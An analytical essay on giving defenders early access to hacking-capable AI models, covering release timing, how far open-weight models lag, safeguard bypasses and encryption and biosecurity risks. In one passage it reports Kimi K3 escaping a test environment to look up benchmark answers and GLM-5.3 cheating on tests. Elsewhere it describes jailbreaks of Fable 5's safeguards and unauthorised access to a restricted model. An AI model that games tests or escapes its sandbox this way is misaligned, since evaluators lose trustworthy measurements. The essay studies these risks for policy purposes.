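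If release depends on the fixes being installed rather than on a fixed date, the delay adapts to how long the work takes. Suppose installing the important fixes will take either 6 weeks or 30, with equal probability. Each week of delay costs users $10 million, and each week of public access before the fixes are in place costs $15 million in attacks. A fixed release after 18 weeks costs $180 million in delay, and half the time it is followed by 12 weeks of attacks, for an average total of $270 million. Waiting for the fixes also takes 18 weeks on average but avoids those attacks, so the average total is $180 million. If attacks cost only $5 million a week, however, the developer should release the model at once.

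A badly chosen condition could keep a model from the public indefinitely. If Anthropic had promised to wait until maintainers had patched 80% of the flaws it reported, Fable 5 would still have been unavailable in November, when the share was 12%. New reports kept arriving, so maintainers could have patched flaws all summer without getting closer to the target. Tying release to a fixed list of flaws, such as the serious ones reported in the first month, would avoid that problem. Counting installed patches would be better still, but the organisations that install them mostly keep those records private.

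If general release depended on partners finishing their work, those who benefit from having a model that their competitors lack would have a reason to finish slowly. A developer that judges its own safeguards would be tempted to declare them ready too soon. A fixed release date avoids both problems. It also restores some of the pressure that makes disclosure deadlines work, because partners know that attackers may have the model soon afterwards.

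Some proposals combine the two. BSA's *Cybersecurity Professionals First* (2026), from a trade association of software companies, suggests that governments, developers and security specialists jointly manage early access to the most capable models. They would announce how long the restricted phase should last and end the restrictions once near-equivalent models were available. Four Comcast employees, writing for Aspen Digital, want early access to follow public rules like those for disclosing flaws, with timelines that match how quickly defenders can absorb new abilities. BSA's members and Comcast could be among the organisations that get early access, so both groups have an interest in the outcome. But their complaint that developers now decide privately who gets a model and for how long is fair.

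Under coordinated disclosure, researchers publish a flaw either at a fixed deadline or a set time after it is patched. A similar rule for a model would open general access a set time after defenders had fixed an agreed list of flaws, with a latest date in case they never finished. The rule would also need a review when circumstances change. Commey suggests reopening the decision if a comparable foreign model appears, running such models becomes much cheaper, users strip out the safeguards, or defenders fail to deploy the protections they promised. Most of these events would be a reason to release sooner or to stop relying on the delay. A failure by defenders is harder to act on, because more time helps only if something will make them work faster.

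## What ends the defenders' head start?

Anthropic decided when the public got Fable 5, but it couldn't stop attackers from getting a similar ability in other ways. They could use another developer's model, get past the safeguards on a public model, or gain access to the restricted one. Any of these would end the head start for every unpatched flaw. An attacker might also find a single unpatched flaw independently, which would end the head start only for that flaw.

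### How far behind are open-weight models?

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares the hacking abilities of two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with those of closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI trusts the network result less because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. Together, the two results put the gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

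A later test fits this range. The main simulated attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, reached step 17 on average in July. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, averaged 16 steps according to Mosk, so the lag was about five months.

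Other groups estimate a similar lag. Lyptus Research puts it at 5.7 months, based on 291 hacking tasks, according to The Decoder. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry finds that the newer GLM-5.3 scores as well on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI finds a shorter lag in general ability, averaging four months since January 2026.

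These estimates have errors in both directions. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum post, notes that the first model to pass a given score has often been a little lucky. Benchmarks usually include more closed models, so closed models have more chances to be lucky, which makes the gap look longer than it is. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it didn't tune its tests to them. But some open-weight models cheat. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 escaped a test environment and looked up a benchmark's answers online. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on tests by the security company Irregular. Undetected cheating would make the gap look too short, although closed models may cheat as well.

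A lag measured in June is also a lag behind an older model. An open-weight model took four months to match Opus 4.6 on short tasks, but AISI warned that this didn't show how soon one would match Mythos Preview, which was a much larger jump.

### When did one match Mythos Preview?

The clearest evidence comes from ExploitBench, which tests whether models can exploit flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The last two scores in this table come from Z.ai's own tests, as reported in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

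| Model | Who could use it in 2026 | Score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Glasswing partners, from April | 57.2% | Mosk |
| GPT-5.5 | the public, with safeguards, from April | 40.7% | Mosk |
| GLM-5.2 | anyone, from June | 24% | UK AISI / CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | anyone, from late July | 32% | UK AISI / CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | anyone, from about the end of August | 54.4% | *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* |
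| Claude Mythos 5 | vetted organisations, from June | 78.0% | *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* |

In July, open-weight models still looked far behind Mythos Preview. Kimi K3 didn't gain full control with any of the 41 flaws, while the best closed models did so with 20 on average. About a month later, GLM-5.3 came within three points of Mythos Preview by Z.ai's scoring. Z.ai has an interest in a high score, but its figures for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 nearly match the governments', so its scoring is probably comparable.

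Z.ai had launched GLM-5.3 by 17 August and planned to publish its parameters about two weeks later. The best estimate for the first near match is therefore the end of August, about 145 days after Glasswing's launch. Although Anthropic had reason to play down a competitor's model, Fasano and colleagues at the company wrote in September that models with abilities similar to Mythos Preview's "have now arrived".

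Barry's index gives a less clear result. Six to seven months before GLM-5.3's launch was January or February, before the public knew about Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 may be close to Mythos Preview at building exploits but weaker at other parts of an attack. That would make it less useful for a long attack on a well-defended company, but it was still good enough to attack six releases of Firefox.

Attackers had a choice of such models by November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that Moonshot had published the parameters of its new model. Constantin notes that DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on Moonshot's own exploit test, compared with 81% for the Moonshot model, which the company had deliberately weakened. An attacker could download DeepSeek's model instead, so one developer's restraint does little to extend the head start once another has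 published a model of similar skill.

By then the defenders also had a better model. Glasswing partners could use Mythos 5 from June, so they were still well ahead of anyone using GLM-5.3. A better model can find flaws that the attackers' model misses, but it doesn't protect a system if GLM-5.3 can exploit a flaw and the owner hasn't installed the fix.

In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argued that the important change came even earlier. Attackers who run GLM-5.2 privately don't risk being noticed and banned, as they would with a hosted model. Saxe expected criminals to start selling access to such models, much as they sell stolen passwords, and complained that defenders were meanwhile being denied Mythos. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (2026) judged at the time that the model was competitive on specific security tasks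 but not at building exploits. Saxe was therefore early about exploits but right that attackers don't need the best model, as the PaperCut attacker showed by breaking into 395 organisations with a DeepSeek model.

Price matters too. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker can run the cheaper model about 45 times for the same money, which helps against many easy targets but not with a step the model can never complete.

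### How well have safeguards held?

Closed rivals caught up much faster than open-weight ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out about two weeks after Glasswing began. Digital Today reports that it solved 71.4% of AISI's hardest tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview. Those scores overstate how close the two models were because many of the early benchmarks were too easy to separate them, as Epoch AI explains. By August the gap in exploit-writing had nearly closed, with GPT-5.6 Sol scoring 76.5% on ExploitBench in Z.ai's tests and Mythos 5 scoring 78.0%. But a closed model helps attackers only if they can get past its safeguards.

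Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards within three days of its release, but the failure was narrow. They used the model to identify flaws, whereas its rarest ability was building exploits, and Anthropic later blocked the researchers' technique. Claude's safeguards also held when Anthropic tested them against simple techniques, but a skilled attacker would try more than those, and AISI had made some progress towards a universal jailbreak before launch. The evidence supports relying on these safeguards for months against casual attackers, but not against a government agency.

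A developer can fix a bypass only after learning about it. A criminal who finds one will keep it secret, so a lack of further reports is only weak evidence that the safeguards still work.

Open-weight models have been much easier to misuse. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards let it help build exploits, and Kimi K3's didn't stop it from attempting attacks in the joint assessment. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's tasks but complied after a few repeated requests.

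Z.ai took more care with GLM-5.3. Baptista and Chen report that it first shared the model with selected partners, describing this step in language that echoed Glasswing's, and added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. It also trained the model to reject malicious tasks. An AI governance researcher they quote knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying an open release. But these protections did little once people had downloaded the model, and the two-week head start was too short for the partners' customers to install many fixes.

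### Unauthorised access to the restricted model

eWeek's *Anthropic May Open Mythos Cyber AI to the Public Within Weeks* cites a report that at least one unauthorised group gained access to Mythos Preview. The article apparently predates Fable 5's release and dates that report to the previous month, so the group must have got in within about eight weeks of Glasswing's launch. Defenders therefore lost their head start over that group before the public release.

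Stolen access is less serious than stolen parameters. A developer can cut off an intruder who uses the model through the developer's servers, and can check records of the intruder's queries. Someone who copies the parameters has the equivalent of an open-weight model without waiting for one to be released.

Adding partners makes unauthorised access more likely, just as warning more distributors about the PHP flaws made a leak more likely. If each organisation carried a hypothetical 1% risk, the chance of at least one intruder would be 39% for 50 organisations and 87% for 200. A larger programme therefore depends more on the developer's ability to detect and remove intruders. Expanding Glasswing may still have been right, because one criminal group with temporary access may do less harm than leaving 150 operators of critical systems without the model.

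### How often do two people find the same flaw?

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (RAND, 2017) studied about 200 exploits that a private group had kept secret, and estimated that outsiders publicly disclosed 5.7% of the underlying flaws per year. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) looked at reports of flaws in browsers, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL, and found that 15% to 20% of the flaws had at least two independent finders within a year.

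RAND studied flaws that skilled attackers had chosen to keep, which were probably hard to find, and counted a second discovery only if it became public. Herr and colleagues counted repeated reports about popular products that many researchers search. If discoveries come at a steady rate, outsiders would find about 2% of flaws in the 145 days before GLM-5.3's parameters came out, based on RAND's figure, or 6% to 8%, based on Herr and colleagues'. Most of those finders would be researchers who report the flaw, so the chance that an attacker finds it is lower still.

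AI has probably raised these rates. In 2026, Calif and Wiz independently found the same PHP flaw, which had been in the code since at least 2024. GLM-5.3 found the same unpublished Firefox flaw in every attempt on the latest releases. That is more worrying than two people finding the same flaw, because thousands of attackers can download the same model and aim it at the same program. If AI made rediscovery ten times faster than in RAND's data, outsiders would find about 21% of flaws in 145 days.

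Some evidence suggests that attackers hadn't rediscovered many of Glasswing's flaws by September. If they had, a large share of the flaws that partners disclosed after the launch would already have been under attack. Mosk found that this share fell by about 70% relative to Chinese companies and 60% relative to large companies elsewhere. However, attackers may have held some of the flaws without using them or without being caught. Most of the period studied came before GLM-5.3, so the result may not hold for 2027.

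### The times side by side

| Event | Days | Counted from |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers bypass Fable 5's safeguards | 3 or fewer | Fable 5's release |
| An unauthorised group uses Mythos Preview | under 60 | Glasswing's launch |
| The public gets Fable 5 | 63 | Glasswing's launch |
| Half of users have the fix, fast route | about 63 to 72 | report to the vendor |
| Half of users have the fix, slow route | about 139 to 162 | report to the vendor |
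| An open-weight model nearly matches Mythos Preview | about 145 | Glasswing's launch |
| An open-weight model usually matches a closed one | about 120 to 210 | the closed model's release |
| Outsiders find 2% to 8% of flaws, at 2017 rates | 145 | first discovery |

The fast route is Chrome's median time to fix a flaw reported by outsiders plus the 27 days that silent updates took to reach half of the machines in one study. The slow route is the Zero Day Initiative's median time to a fix plus Verizon's median of 43 days for organisations to finish installing one. Both totals are rough because they add medians from different sources.

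On the fast route, a flaw that Mythos Preview found in the first week could be fixed on half of the affected machines more than two months before GLM-5.3 became available to download. On the slow route, the fix reached half of the organisations at about the same time as GLM-5.3 became available, or later if the flaw was found after the first week or two. The flaws that Anthropic itself reported to open-source maintainers were patched more slowly than on either route. In November, two months after attackers could first download GLM-5.3, most of those flaws still had no known patch.

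The table also shows a limit on how long a developer can usefully wait. The 168-day window from the Oracle's Gambit would have ended more than three weeks after GLM-5.3 arrived. In those weeks, defenders outside Glasswing would have had neither Mythos Preview nor Fable 5, while attackers had a model close to them in capability.

### Can early access shorten its own head start?

The announcement of Mythos Preview showed every rival that such a model was possible and valuable enough to restrict. This may have encouraged Z.ai, which deliberately rewarded GLM-5.3 in training for finding flaws. But Mythos Preview's ability came from general progress in reasoning about code, which Z.ai's rivals were pursuing anyway. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai didn't intend its model to become as good at building exploits as it did. The 145-day lag is near the short end of the usual range,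 which is consistent with the announcement having helped a little, but lags had been shrinking since 2025.

A public release gives rivals far more opportunity for distillation, or training on another model's answers, than a programme with 200 vetted partners. The Decoder raises the possibility that distillation explains why Kimi K3 trails US models so badly on exploits. If Moonshot trained K3 on the answers of a public model whose safeguards blocked exploit-writing, it would have learned to program well without seeing many exploits. In that case, defender-first access and classifiers would both help keep the ability to write exploits from spreading, even while general coding skill spreads quickly.

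Published fixes are the more serious problem. Ament and colleagues point out that fixes from programmes such as Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak can also guide attackers. The head start on each flaw ends when its fix becomes public, even if the model stays restricted for another year.

Holding back the fixes would be worse, because the flaws would still exist when attackers got a model that could find them. It's better to publish fixes early in the head start, before attackers have a cheap way to turn them into exploits. A fix published in May gave most users more than three months to install it before GLM-5.3's parameters came out. Users who received a fix in October had only the time an attacker needed to run the model, which was 12 hours to two days for Firefox.

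## Does the reasoning hold where the fix takes years?

Once Mozilla ships a fix, a Firefox user can install it in minutes, so a head start of a few months can give defenders time to do most of the work. Replacing the mathematics that encrypts internet traffic takes years, and no software update can make people immune to a new virus. It is therefore unclear how far the evidence from software applies to cryptography and biology.

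### What Anthropic and OpenAI found

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models in recent months. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so organisations have to switch to different algorithms rather than correct a programming mistake. The companies didn't name the algorithms, publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries.

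They reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) heard about the discovery from its US partner through classified channels. At least one private company also knew early. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, saying his company had been briefed.

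The public first heard of the weaknesses on 2 December, when the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive US government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. Cryptographers designed these newer algorithms to resist quantum computers, which could in theory break much of today's encryption. According to Anthropic and OpenAI, the new standards use different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses. The NSA and two other US agencies said the same day that there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

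The British response was similar. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, called the discovery new and valid but said he didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit it. The agency kept its existing timetable.

Outside experts were more sceptical. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reports that they saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to move quickly. Two days later, the companies confirmed in a statement that the weaknesses were real, but did not confirm how close anyone was to a working attack. Prince advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two main families of older public-key algorithms. That assumption is sensible for planning, but it doesn't establish which algorithms are weak.

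Some of the confusion came from a different result that Anthropic had published on 30 November, a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two of the new post-quantum standards. The US standards agency, NIST (2026), assessed that work and remains confident in the standards.

Anthropic has been much more open about weaknesses that endanger nobody. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures. No production system was affected, so attackers had nothing to use it on, and publishing it gave cryptographers a reason to avoid or repair the design. The December findings concern algorithms in daily use, and the companies kept the details secret.

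Even the limited announcement is risky, because rivals learn from it that there is something to find. In the OCaml case, a rough hint was enough for an AI agent to find a flaw, though a new mathematical attack is presumably much harder to find than a mistake in a web component. But governments could hardly have asked thousands of organisations to hurry without giving a reason. The PHP maintainers could prepare their fix in a small group, whereas almost every organisation has to take part in replacing an encryption algorithm.

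### Why a later fix doesn't protect old messages

When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers first agree on a secret key by exchanging public values. The key stays secret because working it out from those values would take far too long. The computers then use the key to encrypt everything else they send each other.

An eavesdropper can record the whole conversation, including the public values. If a faster way to solve the mathematical problem appears ten years later, the eavesdropper can compute the old key and read the recording. By then the bank may have switched to a better algorithm, but that protects only new conversations. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) calls this tactic by its common name, "harvest now, decrypt later". According to the NSA, adversaries are already collecting encrypted information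 for this purpose.

Protecting encrypted secrets therefore takes a longer head start than fixing an ordinary flaw. Let W be the date an organisation stops using the weak algorithm, A the date attackers can break it, and x the time for which a message has to stay secret. The last message sent under the old algorithm is safe only if

W + x ≤ A.

If defenders learn of the weakness on date D, the head start they need is therefore

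A − D ≥ (W − D) + x.

Suppose a government agency learns of the weakness in December 2026, finishes replacing the algorithm at the end of 2030, and handles files that must stay secret for ten years. Attackers would have to remain unable to exploit the weakness until the end of 2040. The agency would need a 14-year head start, only four years of which are for installing the fix.

Digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or made a program, are different because someone who learns to forge one in 2032 can't use it to impersonate the bank in a conversation that ended in 2027. Organisations mostly just have to replace signatures before attackers can forge them, which may be why official timetables allow slightly longer for signatures. Signatures still need replacing early in devices that will trust the same one for decades, such as industrial equipment that uses it to check updates.

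### A four-year move and a head start of months

Governments had set their timetables before the December announcement, because of quantum computers. *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026) gives US civilian agencies a five-phase plan. *The Next Frontier of Quantum Innovation* gives the exact dates for those agencies' most important systems, and Mondaq's *Migrating from Traditional Algorithms to Post-Quantum Cryptography* gives the dates for national security systems.

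| Systems | What has to change | Date |
|---|---|---|
| US national security | new purchases | from 2027 |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's own | all of them | first half of 2027 |
| US civilian agencies' most important | agreeing on keys | end of 2030 |
| Britain's highest-priority | move to post-quantum cryptography | end of 2030 |
| US civilian agencies' most important | digital signatures | end of 2031 |
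| US civilian agencies' remaining, and all national security | everything else | 2035 |

Vought's first phase, which runs into 2027, is mostly for finding out where agencies use the old algorithms. Some equipment can't run the new ones and has to be replaced. In its guidance, the NSA tells operators to identify equipment they can't patch (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). For systems that can't yet be upgraded, larger versions of established algorithms, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, may serve as a stopgap, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026).

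Parts of the internet can move much faster. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of UK internet traffic, and that people whose devices update automatically will get it without doing anything. A few browser makers and cloud companies can switch a large share of all connections, much as Microsoft can fix a flaw for all its customers. The rest, including old equipment and private networks, is slower to change.

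To see how much an early switch helps, suppose an attacker has recorded all of an organisation's traffic, sent at a steady rate, and learns to break the old algorithm at the end of 2028. The table gives the amount of traffic the attacker can read while it is still sensitive.

| Messages must stay secret for | Switch at the end of 2030 | Switch in mid-2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 12 years' worth | 8.5 years' worth |
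| 1 year | 3 years' worth | none |
| 1 month | 2 years and 1 month's worth | none |

Switching three and a half years earlier completely protects an organisation whose secrets expire quickly, but removes only 29% of the exposure for one whose secrets last ten years. Keeping the attack secret for another six months helps less. In the top row, it removes half a year of traffic from either column, about 4% of the total for the late switch and 6% for the early one.

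A head start of months mainly helps organisations that can switch within months. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own switch forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. An agency still making an inventory can use the warning to move its most sensitive traffic first, but it can't finish before a capable rival has had years to look for the same weaknesses. The two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that others could too. Both companies make this point, noting that American laboratories aren't the only ones.

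In a comment that Willison (2026) quoted in July, the cryptographer Matthew Green argued that there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking cryptography, because the world was already moving to new algorithms and could still test them. A decade earlier, the replacement standards didn't exist, and NIST took ten years to choose them. Green's argument holds only if AI doesn't undermine the new algorithms too, and Anthropic's November result, though theoretical, makes that less certain.

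Organisations can hedge by using an old and a new algorithm together, so an attacker has to break both to read a message. Vought's memo permits these hybrid systems but warns that they are complicated and expensive. It also requires agencies to make algorithms easy to replace, which would shorten W − D the next time someone finds a weakness.

### The time it takes to make and deliver a vaccine

In cryptography, the replacement already exists, but a new disease may have no treatment or vaccine when it first appears. COVID-19 is the best-measured example of how quickly one can become available.

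| Event | Date | Days since the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese scientists publish the virus's genetic sequence | 11 January 2020 | 0 |
| Moderna and US government scientists settle on a vaccine design | 13 January 2020 | 2 |
| The first volunteer gets that vaccine in a trial | 16 March 2020 | 65 |
| Britain authorises the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine | 2 December 2020 | 326 |

Covid-19 vaccines were authorised far faster than any earlier vaccine against a new disease, but delivering them took much longer. In January 2022, more than a year after the first authorisation, about 60% of the world's people had received at least one dose, but only about 10% of people in low-income countries had. As with software patches, the slowest group waited far longer than average.

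The 100 Days Mission, which the G7 countries backed in 2021, aims to have a vaccine ready for authorisation and initial large-scale production within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that meeting this target for COVID-19 would have prevented about 8 million more deaths by the end of 2021. Better vaccine design alone wouldn't meet the target, because design took only two of the 326 days and most of the rest went on testing and manufacturing.

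Preparation can shorten this time considerably. In 2025, Uganda began a trial of a vaccine against one type of Ebola four days after declaring an outbreak, because candidate doses already existed. But the vaccine still had to be tested, and this approach works only for diseases that someone has prepared for.

An attacker using a model might choose a disease that nobody has prepared for, and giving vaccine makers the model three months early would do little to counter that. Defenders can use a model to find and remove the software flaws that attackers would look for. But a list of ways to make a virus more dangerous would mostly help an attacker, because nobody can remove the weaknesses in the human body that such a virus would exploit.

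### Screening orders for DNA

One defence does resemble a software fix. Someone building a virus from scratch would usually need to buy DNA, and suppliers can check each order against a list of dangerous sequences. Members of an industry group, who say they represent about 80% of the world's DNA synthesis capacity, have screened orders voluntarily since 2009. In 2024 the US government published rules that would have required researchers with federal money to buy from suppliers that screen. An executive order in May 2025 demanded a revised version within 90 days, but the deadline passed without one.

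Screening has had serious gaps. In a test that the FBI approved, MIT researchers placed disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus with 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. The 2024 result shows that a voluntary system can miss a determined buyer even when most suppliers take part.

The screening software can be patched, though. Researchers at Microsoft used AI to redesign toxins and other dangerous proteins, and found that screening programs missed many of the new versions. They told the programs' makers privately, waited for updates, and published in October 2025, withholding some details. The updated programs caught about 97% of the versions most likely to still work. Coordinated disclosure worked in this biological case because a handful of organisations could make and install the fix.

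### The case for safeguards on the model first

For most other biological risks, the model is one of the few places where a developer can act. A vaccine against an unknown virus comes only after people have begun to fall ill, and a single successful attack could spread far beyond its first victims. A classifier can stop some attempts from starting. That is why Anthropic had classifiers for weapons questions running when it released Claude Opus 4, without first giving defenders an unrestricted version.

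The usual objection is that the same knowledge helps people trying to cure diseases. A vaccine designer and an attacker may both ask how a virus enters human cells. If the classifier blocks both questions, it could do a lot of harm, since even modestly faster vaccine research might save many lives.

Classifiers that block useful research probably cause little delay in an emergency, when trials and manufacturing take most of the time. They do more harm in the years before one. Scientists could design the COVID-19 vaccines in days because they had already spent years studying related coronaviruses, and that kind of research is close to what a cautious classifier blocks. This is a good reason to make classifiers narrow and give qualified researchers a way around them. It is a much weaker reason to release a model with no safeguards, because research can recover from a delay, unlike the people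 a pandemic kills.

Vetting researchers is an imperfect safeguard. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Such a person would pass most checks on identity and purpose, so developers would still need to monitor what vetted users do. As in software, safeguards on one model only delay misuse until an open-weight model of similar skill appears. Developers and governments have to use that time to improve screening, stockpiles and the capacity to make vaccines.

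### When defender-first access can work

Defender-first access depends on whether a fix exists, whether the developer can identify the people who would make and install it, and whether they can finish before the ability spreads.

| Danger | Is there a fix? | Who has to act? | Can they finish first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw in a browser | usually within weeks | one company, through automatic updates | often |
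| A flaw in a home router | if the maker still supports it | the maker and each owner | often not |
| A weak encryption algorithm | yes, but not for recorded messages | almost every organisation | only some |
| A gap in DNA-screening software | usually | a few software makers and their customers | probably |
| A new engineered virus | not at first | vaccine makers, governments and billions of people | almost certainly not |

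A missing fix is the hardest of these problems for a developer to overcome. If a fix exists but there are too many defenders to vet, a few large companies may be able to install it for everyone else, as with encrypted web traffic. If installation is slow, money and engineers can speed it up. When no fix exists, early access can still help researchers look for one, but a general release date that assumes they will succeed is a guess.

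The answers can also differ within one model. A model that finds browser flaws may know a great deal about biological viruses too, but a bank's security team needs only the first ability. The developer can relax the cyber safeguards for that team and leave the biological ones in place.
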